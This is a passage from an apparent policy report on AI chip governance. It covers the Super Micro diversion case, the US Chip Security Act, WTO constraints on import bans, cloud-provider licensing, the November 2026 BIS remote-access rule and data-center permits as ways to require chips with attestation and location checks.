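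Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The case involves about $2.5 billion worth of servers. At an assumed $300,000 each, that is about 8,300 servers containing 67,000 accelerators. If the charges are true, they reveal a weakness in any system that relies on paperwork, because the alleged smuggler held a senior position at the kind of company whose documents customs officers trust.

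Nvidia has also changed its position. In 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer. According to Faisal, Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Past chip smuggling into China doesn't directly test an import ban, because the chips were usually legal in the third countries they passed through and Chinese customs had no duty to enforce American export law. Under an import ban, a participating state would be enforcing its own rule at its own border. It would also allow compliant accelerators in, so most buyers would have little reason to pay a smuggler. The most likely customers would be people who wanted cheap older chips or computing power that no regulator could see. The rule most needs to stop the second group, though it may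 be small.

Random inspections would not deter smugglers much. If officers opened 5% of shipments, a smuggler who split a cargo into ten shipments would have a 60% chance of getting everything through, and would lose 5% of the goods on average. A buyer who badly wanted unmonitored chips could easily cover that loss. Deterrence would have to come mostly from heavy penalties or checks at the data center.

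### The Chip Security Act as a mirror image

The US Chip Security Act would put the check on the other side of the border, where chips leave a country. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out a detailed version in June, when the Michigan Republican offered the Act as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. The security mechanism it would require for exported chips must allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The Commerce Department could choose among several:

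- regular audits or stocktakes at the buyer's site
- signed statements from a company, normally one with its headquarters in the United States, that it still controls all its chips
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server
- any other method that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

Only the timing check has to involve the chip itself. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, a chip going to Malaysia might need a timing check, while one going to Britain might need only a company's assurance.

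Breaking the rule would violate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which carries criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes, to impose obligations on foundries that only fabricate other companies' designs, or to regulate chips inside the United States. A rule on deployment would cover those domestic chips.

Congress has loosened the bill over time. An early text published by the House Select Committee on China gave Commerce 180 days to make licence holders report chips that had gone missing or shown signs of tampering. The version a House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, allowed a year but still called for a final rule that "includes" a reporting requirement. Under Huizenga's June text, the rule "may include" one. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an operator could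 move anything it wanted to hide before the inspectors came.

Commerce would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, and could require designers, sellers and others in the supply chain to supply the information. The record would be very useful to other countries, because a participating state with access could check an importer's serial numbers against it. Rehman argues that the record should be mandatory.

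Export and import rules would also affect competition differently. The Act would burden only American products, and Transformer reports the worry that foreign buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. To address this, Huizenga's text would let Commerce waive the rule, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if foreign chips outside the rule became a serious enough problem. Under an import ban, Nvidia and Huawei would have to meet the same standard to sell in the importing country. Local operators, however, would lose access to cheaper chips without the features, which their rivals abroad could still buy.

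The Act has had little recorded opposition in Congress. The Lobby News' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists a 42–0 vote in the House Foreign Affairs Committee, but Bloomberg Government described it as a voice vote. The full House had not voted on the Act as a separate bill, and its supporters turned to the defence bill because Congress passes one every year. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reports that the House approved its defence bill in July by 216 to 212. That vote was largely along party lines and was on $1.15 trillion of military spending, so it is weak evidence of how much support chip rules have.

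That month, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate's version of the NDAA would include the Act and two other chip bills. China's embassy in Washington protested, warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

By December 4 the three bills were close to passing. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include them, that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval they needed the day before, and that the final text was due within days. There is precedent for a late removal. In December 2025 lawmakers kept another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defence bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described this as a lobbying victory for Nvidia. In Marketplace's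 *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), the head of an advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. That story came out the day Scott gave his approval, so the figure may be too low.

Newsroom America reports that Representative Bill Foster plans a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. If the bill covered American data centers, it would be much closer to a deployment-side rule than the Chip Security Act is.

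### Would trade law allow the ban?

Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, forbids most import bans by members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). A member state would very probably violate Article XI if it banned imports of chips without governance features but let its own factories keep selling them domestically.

The outcome changes if the same requirement applies to domestic chips. Under a note to Article III, a rule that applies to both domestic and imported products counts as internal regulation, even if the state enforces it on imports at the border. The state must then treat imports no less favourably than similar domestic goods. Extending the ban to domestic chips would therefore solve much of the legal problem and also close a gap in coverage.

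Two WTO disputes show what kinds of bans are allowed. France banned asbestos from every source, Canada challenged the ban, and the WTO's Appellate Body upheld it in 2001. The United States banned flavoured cigarettes in 2009 but exempted menthol. Most of the clove cigarettes it banned came from Indonesia, while American companies made most of the menthol ones, and the United States lost the dispute in 2012. A chip rule could fail for the same reason if its exemptions happened to favour domestic designs. A state with no chipmakers of its own faces less risk under Article III, but Article I would still require it to treat foreign suppliers equally.

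Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, mandatory product standards also may not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim, and the agreement lists national security as one. Members must specify performance instead of design where appropriate, so a law that required Nvidia's method of attestation would be much harder to defend than one that any maker's method could satisfy. Members normally have to notify other members of a draft, consider their comments, and leave about six months between publication and enforcement.

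A challenger's best argument on necessity might come from the Chip Security Act. If the United States accepts on-site audits as proof that nobody has diverted a chip, the challenger could argue that another state doesn't need to require a feature in the chip. The state could answer that audits are slow and infrequent, whereas a chip can report every day. This answer is good for location checks and stronger for workload checks, which an auditor could not perform by walking through a building.

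If the rule failed these tests, the state could turn to Article XXI, which allows a member to take action it "considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The clause most likely to apply covers war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States says each country may judge for itself whether the exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. One panel accepted Russia's defence in 2019 because of its conflict with Ukraine, while others rejected the American defence of steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022. A general concern about dangerous AI would probably not qualify as an emergency between states.

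Losing a WTO dispute might not matter much. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government can block a ruling against it by appealing. The EU, China and Japan have agreed to use a substitute appeals system among themselves, so they would find it harder to ignore a loss to another participant.

A feature requirement that covered all chips equally and that any manufacturer could meet would therefore have a good chance of surviving. A ban that applied only to imports would probably depend on the security exception.

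### Which existing powers could a state use?

The closest American power is a set of rules on information and communications technology supply chains, based on a 2019 executive order. They let the Commerce Department prohibit the import, installation or use of technology that poses an undue risk, so they could apply to chips already in the country. In January 2025 Commerce used them to restrict Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars, and required some importers and carmakers to file declarations of conformity. But the rules apply only to technology with ties to a "foreign adversary". They might cover a Huawei accelerator, but not a chip without governance features that an American company designed and TSMC made in Taiwan.

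Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 has no such limit on origin. It lets the president "adjust" imports that threaten national security, and it was the basis for the January 2026 chip tariff. Presidents have also used it to block oil imports from Iran and Libya. A new statute would be safer, because nobody appears to have used Section 232 to require a feature in a product, and it would not cover chips made in America.

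The EU's product law is a more natural starting point. Manufacturers put the CE mark on a product to declare that it meets EU requirements, and importers must check for the mark. The same requirements apply to products made inside the EU. The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties begin in December 2027, will extend this system to the security of most hardware and software with a data connection. The Act would not require chips to report their location or workload, so lawmakers would have to add those requirements.

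They would also have to decide what triggers the duty. Much EU product law applies when a company supplies a product to someone else. A chip rule with that trigger could miss companies that design accelerators for their own data centers, as Google and Amazon do. Some EU laws also apply when a company first puts a product into service, and a chip rule would need the same wording to cover these companies.

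## How would licensing cloud providers work?

A cloud licence would let a company rent out computing power only from chips with governance features. A regulator could keep checking the chips for as long as the company rents them out, whereas an import ban allows only one check, at the border. No country appears to issue such a licence. The closest existing rule, which took effect in the United States on November 19, 2026, controls rentals based on who the customer is.

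### Who would need a licence, and for what

Several companies can be involved in supplying the same AI chip. One owns the building and provides power and cooling. Another owns the servers and rents them out by the hour. A reseller may rent 5,000 chips from the server owner and sublet them to startups in smaller lots. The server owner should be the one that needs a licence, because it controls the chips and can install the software that reports on them. Resellers could have a lighter duty to rent only from licence holders, and landlords could be required to name their tenants.

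The law would also have to cover providers that run a customer's training job on their own machines and hand over the finished model. The customer never logs in to a chip but has still bought computing power. If the law covered only rented machines, providers could avoid it by selling finished training runs instead. Selling answers from the provider's own model, as chatbot companies do, is harder to classify. Requiring a licence for it would bring in most of the AI industry, but exempting it would leave out some of the largest users of accelerators.

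To apply, a provider would declare:

- each site, and who owns the building
- the model, serial number and public key of every covered chip
- which sites share a network and can work on one job together
- the resellers it supplies

A cloud provider would not have to name its customers, because whether a chip complies does not depend on who uses it. A state might want customer checks for other reasons, but these would be a separate condition.

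After that, the provider would have to keep proving that the features work. Its chips would send regular attestations and location checks, and it would report any chip that arrived, moved, broke or left. These reports would cover only declared chips, but sales records could help expose others. For example, 10,000 chips can supply at most 7.3 million chip-hours in a 730-hour month, so a provider that declared 10,000 chips and billed for 10 million chip-hours must have used undeclared ones. But if the declared chips were busy only 60% of the time, the provider could also sell the output of up to 4,000 undeclared chips running full-time without exceeding the maximum. The regulator would therefore also need to compare sales with the declared chips' recorded utilization.

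Customers could also check a chip they rent by requesting an attestation from it, and the law could require providers to allow this. If a provider put ordinary customers on undeclared chips, any of those customers could expose the provider, but customers who wanted unmonitored chips would have no reason to report it.

Regulators would hesitate to revoke a large provider's licence, since hospitals and banks might depend on it for computing. Smaller steps would be easier to carry out. The regulator could bar a failing chip from service, then a whole site, and then block new sales. If it finally withdrew the licence, it could give customers perhaps 60 days to move their work. Inspections and fines would have to support these measures.

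### Why regulators look to cloud providers

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud*, the fullest early treatment of the idea, that cloud providers could help regulate AI by securing models and equipment, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules against customers who break them. Providers already know who pays them, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. From the chip count and duration, they can roughly estimate the size of a training run without reading the customer's code or data.

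In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models. A year later, President Trump revoked the order on which the AI reporting requirement was based.

Under a feature licence, the regulator would check the provider's hardware, whereas in Heim and colleagues' scheme the provider monitors its customers on the regulator's behalf. Checking hardware avoids much of the privacy problem, and it doesn't rely on the provider to report a customer who may be worth billions of dollars to it. But the regulator would also learn less. Unless the required feature includes a workload check, a licensed provider could rent a fully compliant cluster to someone training a dangerous model.

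Both approaches benefit from the small number of large providers, but neither covers the very large clusters that developers such as Meta and xAI have built for their own models, except for any capacity they rent to others.

### The American rule of November 2026

For years, American export law let Chinese companies rent chips that they could not buy. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014. However, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that sellers have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary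 could therefore rent H100s from a data center in Malaysia, even though nobody could sell it those chips without a licence.

The new rule mostly closes this route by regulating the hardware that a data center receives. Its official text is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" where older rules used "artificial intelligence". The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence when three things are true:

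1. A company exports advanced chips, or computers containing them, or passes them on within or between foreign countries.
2. It has "knowledge" that they will go to a data center that gives computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company based in Macau or a "Country Group D:5" country, or to a company whose ultimate parent is based there. This group consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.
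3. The computing power supplied to such companies exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total.

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by ignoring warning signs. BIS will consider applications case by case.

The threshold is low by the standards of frontier AI. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the limit. An earlier American rule implies almost the same TPP per chip. It gave many countries a quota of 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 TPP each. It would take fewer chips to reach the limit if they were newer and faster. Still, at full theoretical speed, 758 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about eight days, which is the most that Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would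 allow for a training run.

Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also applies to "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system, so a provider cannot avoid it simply by spreading a customer across several buildings. If a Chinese customer rents 500 H100s at each of two linked sites, the total of 1,000 puts the provider over the limit, whereas each site would be under it if they were not linked. A customer could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected companies, though it would then have to train across slow connections or run smaller jobs.

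The rule also applies to chips after the first sale. If a data center buys accelerators for local customers and later starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in the original export. Export rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here, so a covered chip stays covered inside a server built abroad.

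Data centers that already had such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". An operator that applied promptly could still miss the deadline if BIS were slow to grant the licence. The public can comment until January 19, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. The firm also calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

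Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. This exemption depends on what the chips are used for, which is difficult to check. The same chips could recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night, and neither attestation nor a location check would detect the change.

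A second provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others to the list. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent do not need this licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption does not cover the rule on Chinese customers, so the 12,000,000 limit would still apply to an American cloud company in Malaysia.

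BIS threatens consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a worse status under export law. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which would explain any gaps between it and BIS's earlier practice. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

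### Tighter checks on chip factories

The November rule also affects chips before they reach any cloud. Foundries and packagers must presume that a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a more advanced one, is a controlled AI chip. Until November they had three ways to show otherwise, which 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes for Korean readers:

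- The chip's designer has US approval or authorization.
- The foundry verifies the chip itself.
- A packager with US approval confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion on an H100.

BIS (2026) explained in an April rule that companies seeking a place on its approved lists must apply to a government committee.

A designer that is based in one of the five added countries, or whose ultimate parent is, can now use only the first route, which requires US approval. The same applies to designers from China, Russia and other countries of concern. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces small enough to pass the transistor test. But small, legitimate designers used the other two routes because they had no US approval, and the packagers that took their orders may now lose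 work. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, including Samsung.

This part of the rule resembles a manufacturing-side rule. It does not require governance features, but it would be a convenient place to add that requirement. BIS could approve chip designers only on the condition that their accelerators support attestation, which would leave fewer chips without governance features for cloud providers to buy.

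### Turning a customer rule into a feature rule

None of these requirements depends on a chip's governance features. A Malaysian data center could install accelerators that proved their location every hour and still need a licence to rent 758 H100s to a Chinese company. Section 744.24 would not stop a Japanese data center from renting Japanese customers 100,000 accelerators that lack governance features.

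The main change would be to test the chips instead of the customer. A new clause might bar any company from giving another company access to more than 12,000,000 TPP unless every chip supplying it has passed an approved attestation and location check in the past seven days.

That clause would need a broader legal basis than export law. Section 744.24 applies when someone ships a chip, transfers it or changes its use, but an operator can switch off a governance feature without doing any of these. The duty would have to last as long as the chip was available to rent, and cover chips that never leave the country. The November rule covers overseas data centers, so a Chinese company that rents accelerators in Virginia appears to be outside it. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill examined in the law firm Latham & Watkins's *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance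 Programs* (2026), would extend export controls to remote access, but it would still regulate foreign users and not the equipment in American data centers.

BIS could take a smaller step without new legislation by adding feature requirements to the licences it already issues. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has attached many security and customer-check conditions case by case, including "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for some Middle Eastern projects. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register also let BIS approve some exports to China if the buyer screened its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access and an independent laboratory tested the chips before they left the United States. The laboratory checks performance, but a similar test could confirm that attestation works.

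A Malaysian operator might then receive a licence only if all its new chips ran approved monitoring software. Nvidia's plan to require Fleet Intelligence from foreign neoclouds would make this condition easier to meet. But the condition would cover only operators that need an American licence, and BIS could leave it out of any given licence.

### The validated end user model

American export law also has a program that regulates the data center itself. In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* extended an older scheme for trusted foreign buyers to cover data centers. Normally, an American exporter applies for a licence to ship chips to a particular customer. Under the Data Center Validated End User program, the data center's operator applies once, giving BIS details of its security, ownership and customers and accepting reviews of its site. If BIS approves, exporters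 can ship to the operator without a separate licence each time. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes this as meeting strict requirements "up front" in return for a general authorization.

In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) made the program more complex. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* described this at the time as part of an attempt to give large clusters to trusted companies and countries but keep them from others. "Universal" status would have let a company from the United States or a close ally build in many countries under one approval, as long as it kept most of its computing power at home or in allied states. "National" status would have covered a single country, with a cap on chips. The government never enforced the framework, and the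 November 2026 rule removed most of it.

| | November 2026 rule | Data Center Validated End User | Feature licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What matters most | Who the customer is | Whether the operator is trustworthy | What the chip can prove |
| Who applies | Usually the exporter, sometimes the operator | The operator | The operator |
| Without approval | No large rentals to listed customers | The exporter needs ordinary licences | No large rentals to anyone |
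| Domestic data centers | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The validated end user program is the best administrative model for a feature licence, because it puts continuing duties on a named operator at a known site. BIS could add a requirement to use chips with governance features without changing the program much. But a feature licence would have to be compulsory, because the current program is voluntary and an operator that already has all the chips it wants has little reason to take part in exchange for easier purchases.

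### Renting across a border

Suppose a company in a participating state wants chips that nobody can monitor. It can't import them or rent them at home, so it rents 2,000 H100s in a country without the rule. The company uploads its data, trains for 90 days and downloads the result. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under half an hour. Customs officers would see nothing because no hardware crosses a border, and internet providers could not easily tell the download from other encrypted traffic.

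The payment would be easier to notice. The job uses 4.32 million chip-hours, which would cost $10.8 million at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour. A purchase of this size appears in a company's accounts and often in its tax return, so a ban on buying such services could work reasonably well against established companies, which have auditors and a lot to lose.

The ban would need to define who counts as a buyer. If it covered only companies in the participating state, a foreign subsidiary could sign the contract and send the model to its parent company. The November rule addresses a similar problem by using the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters, and a buying ban could do the same. The ban would also need a threshold, so that a student who rented one chip for a weekend would not break the law.

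Honest buyers would then need a way to comply. A customer could collect signed attestations from the foreign provider's chips and keep them with the invoices. Alternatively, the regulator could license foreign providers that wanted local customers, or accept licences from other participating states. Accepting other states' licences would be cheaper for everyone, but the system would be only as reliable as its weakest regulator.

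Indirect purchases are the hardest to cover, because a company could buy a finished model from a foreign developer, or pay to query it, without renting a chip. Extending the ban to every service that runs on non-compliant accelerators would cut the state off from much of the world's AI. Limiting it to bulk computing and custom training runs would be more realistic, but would leave some ways around the rule.

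A licence would fit trade law better than a flat ban on foreign providers. In 2005, the WTO's Appellate Body held, in a case Antigua brought over online gambling, that the United States had in effect set a quota of zero by prohibiting the remote supply of a service. WTO members may not set such quotas in service sectors they have promised to open, and many have made promises on computer services. A state would have a better defence if it admitted any foreign provider with compliant chips and held its own providers to the same standard.

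The United States has another option because foreign data centers want American chips. It can supply chips on conditions that still apply abroad, as the November rule does, instead of policing the customers. A participating state that only imports accelerators lacks this leverage over foreign providers, and would have to rely on its own buyers or persuade chip-producing states to help.

### What would it cost smaller and foreign providers?

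The early evidence about the November rule's costs is mostly prediction. An unnamed Thai industry source told The Nation Thailand (*US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19*, 2026) that purchases would become slower and more expensive for local data centers. The data centers would have to find out who ultimately owns each customer and whether that customer passes its capacity to someone else. If they turned customers away, expensive chips could stand idle. The source expected some projects to be delayed or redesigned, especially those planned around Chinese clients.

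The same source thought Amazon, Microsoft and Google would suffer least, because American companies can use the exemption for the five countries. Customers who want reliable access to the newest chips might move to those three, and Chinese cloud companies in Thailand might turn to Chinese accelerators. This is one person's forecast from the week the rule began, and the source works in the Thai industry and so has an interest in emphasizing the damage. But the exemption's advantage to American firms is clear from the rule itself.

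Under a feature licence, the state could hold every provider to the same test, whatever its nationality. Much of the expense in Thailand comes from investigating customers, which a rule covering only chip features would not require. The monitoring software can also be cheap, since Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence for free.

Staff costs would still take a larger share of revenue at small providers. If a compliance team costs $1 million a year, a provider with 1,000 chips pays $1,000 per chip each year, or about 11 cents an hour. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, that is over 4% of revenue even if every chip is rented out all year. A provider with 100,000 chips and the same team would pay about a tenth of a cent per chip per hour. Large providers would need bigger teams, but probably not 100 times bigger.

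A threshold at 12,000,000 TPP would spare the smallest companies. Those just above it could share an outside compliance service, or the regulator could run the checking software itself and charge by the chip. These measures would reduce the disadvantage but not remove it, and they would do little for a provider whose business is renting out older chips cheaply. Fleet Intelligence cannot attest an H100, so if the law required attestation immediately, such a provider could lose the use of most of its chips, while a richer competitor could buy new ones.

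## How would data-center permits work, and what happens to chips already installed?

A state could refuse a company land, electricity and permission to build a data center unless the company installed only chips with governance features. This condition could cover companies that build data centers for their own AI models. Those companies would not need a cloud licence because they rent nothing out. The state would have to decide what to do about the millions of AI chips already in data centers.

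### Which permissions does a large data center need?

A developer usually needs at least four permissions, which come from different authorities.

| Permission | Who usually grants it | How well a chip condition would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Land use | A city or county in the United States; the local planning authority in England | Poorly, because planners mostly consider effects on the area and decide once |
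| Construction | Local building officials | Poorly, because they check structure, wiring and fire safety, often before any servers arrive |
| Grid connection | The utility or grid operator, under an energy regulator's rules | Better, because the site depends on the supply for as long as it runs |
| Backup power | State or local air regulators in the United States; the Environment Agency in England | Partly, because some permits need renewal but they concern pollution |

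Local land-use rules mostly deal with a development's effects on its neighbours. *Fort Worth's Data Center Test* (Chernicoff, 2026) describes proposed rules in the Texas city that cover noise, cooling, demands on the grid and the distance between a data center and nearby property. A council would have trouble adding chip requirements to such rules. In England, for example, planning conditions must be relevant to planning, and a chip's ability to prove its location has little to do with how a company uses land.

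A national minister could weigh national security more easily than a local council could. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can opt into the UK's regime for nationally significant infrastructure, in which the Secretary of State decides instead of the council. But a developer that disliked a chip condition could still apply to the council, so the condition would have to apply to both routes.

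Some governments already use one permit to enforce unrelated demands. In Pennsylvania, according to Digi.no's *Datasentre må sørge for strøm, nett, miljø og arbeid*, Governor Josh Shapiro requires data centers to meet certain conditions before the state's environment department will process their applications. They must pay for all the new power generation and transmission they need, show that their finances are in order, and be open with local residents. A governor could add a chip condition, though a successor could remove it just as easily.

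Data-center permits only work where the law recognizes data centers as a category. Thailand has few laws specifically about them, and Tom's Hardware's *Thailand asks data center operators to suspend 49 buildouts* mentions the problem of a data center zoned as a "warehouse" next to a hospital. In September 2026 the government asked companies to pause 49 projects while it drafted rules, but it could not force them to.

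A grid connection gives a government more leverage. Getting one in Britain can take years, so developers might accept many conditions in return for a faster connection. Because a utility's engineers could not judge whether a chip's attestation was genuine, the utility could ask for a certificate from the chip regulator before switching on the power. The regulator could also tell the utility to disconnect a site that lost its certificate.

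Operators that generate their own electricity would escape this check. Britain plans to let "exceptionally strategic" data centers use on-site generation, such as gas turbines, while they wait for a grid connection. Generator permits could cover these sites, but regulators often grant such permits with little scrutiny. TechRadar's *AI data centers are using the same Texas permit category* reports that data centers in Texas run thousands of diesel generators under a permit designed for businesses such as dry cleaners. Some operators don't get a permit at all. Hale (2026), in *New Jersey hits data center with 'record' $1.1m fine*, describes a site in Vineland where a drone revealed 62 gas generators without permits.

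### Why a building permit is not enough

A data center can last for decades, longer than the chips inside it. Large cloud companies typically spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts, so a building that opens in 2027 and runs for 25 years could go through four or five generations of chips. Operators usually need no new planning or building permission to swap servers in existing racks, so a chip condition in the original permit might apply only to the first generation.

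The company that holds the permit may not own the chips. In a co-location data center, customers bring their own servers, so a condition in the building permit would bind an operator who may not know which chips are in a customer's locked cage.

A chip rule would therefore need an operating permit, which a site must hold for as long as it runs. U.S. air-pollution law already requires a large source of pollution to get one permit before construction and another to operate. The operating permit lasts at most five years.

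Singapore has recently created something similar for data centers. Lee (2026), in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, reports that parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on October 7, 2026. It creates two licences:

- A data center that needs at least 3 megawatts for its computing equipment must have a licence that sets standards of energy efficiency.
- A data center that needs at least 10 megawatts must have a licence that covers physical security, cybersecurity, recovery from disasters and the reporting of incidents. Cloud providers that average at least S$100 million a year in revenue from users in Singapore need this licence too.

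About two-thirds of Singapore's 70 data centers cross the thresholds for the second licence. The regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore. The published outline doesn't mention governance features, but the government will set detailed requirements later in codes of practice, which it can revise without a new act. A state that copied this structure could add attestation to a code now and workload checks in several years, if they become available.

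It would need different thresholds, though. An eight-chip H100 server uses about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts can run about 8,000 H100s and 3 megawatts about 2,400. The November 2026 American rule on cloud rentals applies above 758 H100s, which need less than 1 megawatt. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so a fixed limit in megawatts would allow more unregulated computing power every year. A limit in total processing performance (TPP) would avoid this. The regulator could still use electricity demand to help decide which sites to ask about their chips.

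At an assumed $300,000 per eight-chip server, 8,000 H100s would cost $300 million. Singapore's fine of S$1 million or New Jersey's record fine of $1.1 million would each be less than 1% of that. A penalty based on turnover, or the loss of the permit, would matter much more to a large operator.

### When would the regulator check again?

A regulator could review the chips whenever an operator refits a site, or at fixed intervals. A refit review is most useful before the new chips go into service. But an operator could avoid refit reviews by making small changes. If the law required a review for any delivery of more than 758 H100s, an operator with 10,000 chips could replace 500 a month and finish replacing them all in 20 months without a review. The law should therefore count all the chips an operator has installed since its last review toward the threshold.

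Fixed renewals are harder to avoid but can come too late. With a five-year permit, an operator could install non-compliant chips just after one renewal and retire them just before the next. Annual renewals would shorten this period but would create more work for everyone.

A sensible permit would combine the two. The operator would declare each new chip's serial number and public key before switching it on. The regulator would inspect after large cumulative changes and renew the permit every few years. Between inspections, the chips would have to keep passing regular attestation and location checks. In a co-location site, each tenant with enough chips would need its own permit, and the landlord could not legally supply power to a tenant that needed a permit but lacked one.

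### Have governments already put conditions on chips?

The closest American example was President Biden's executive order of January 14, 2025, which appears in the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It told the Departments of Defense and Energy to lease federal land to companies for very large AI data centers. Several of the planned lease terms concerned hardware or security:

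- The operator would follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, which covered the equipment on the site as well as the AI models.
- It would buy an "appropriate share" of its most advanced chips from American factories, or make a plan to qualify such chips for use.
- It would sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to help evaluate the models at the site.

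The order also called for regulations within a year on "heightened safeguards to protect computing hardware" at military sites, with penalties for violations. Officials would have reviewed these rules at least annually, so the requirements could have changed over the life of a data center. Officials could have added chip governance features to the rules fairly easily.

But the chip-purchase term depended on where the chips were made, not on what they could be used to prove. The order also covered only companies that chose to build on federal land. President Trump revoked it on July 23, 2025, about six months before the hardware regulations were due.

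Trump's replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), aims to speed up construction. It offers loans, grants, tax incentives and faster environmental reviews to projects that meet certain criteria, such as adding more than 100 megawatts of demand. It mentions semiconductors only as components whose production can also qualify for support, and sets no conditions on the chips in a data center. A later administration could make governance features a condition of these benefits. The order also lets the military lease land for data centers "subject to security and force protection considerations", which gives the Defense Department some room to set its own hardware terms.

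Britain uses similar incentives. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) sets out tests that are voluntary for most data centers. "Strategic" data centers must meet them to receive extra government help, including quicker access to the grid. One test is to make a "meaningful contribution" to developing and deploying British AI hardware, which again concerns where hardware comes from. China has likewise told state-funded data centers to avoid foreign AI chips.

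European rules on data centers mostly require reporting. Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, a data center with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report annually on its operations, including its energy use, water use and waste heat. That threshold is low enough to be useful for a chip rule, since 500 kilowatts can run only about 400 H100s. The reports include a measure of server capacity but no list of chips, and the directive exempts sites used only for defence or civil protection. A separate EU cybersecurity law, NIS2, requires data-center companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents, but neither law requires operators to prove what their chips can do.

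A British bill would create comparable security duties. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments to it on November 24. The UK government proposes that data-center operators report incidents that "could have had" a significant impact on their service, even if they did not. An operator that switched off a location check would probably have nothing to report, because the data center would keep working normally. A chip rule would therefore have to list disabling a governance feature as a reportable incident.

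Regulators could add a requirement at several points in these laws. It is unclear whether operators would accept one, because Biden's order ended before anyone could see how its hardware terms worked.

### How quickly would new chips displace old ones?

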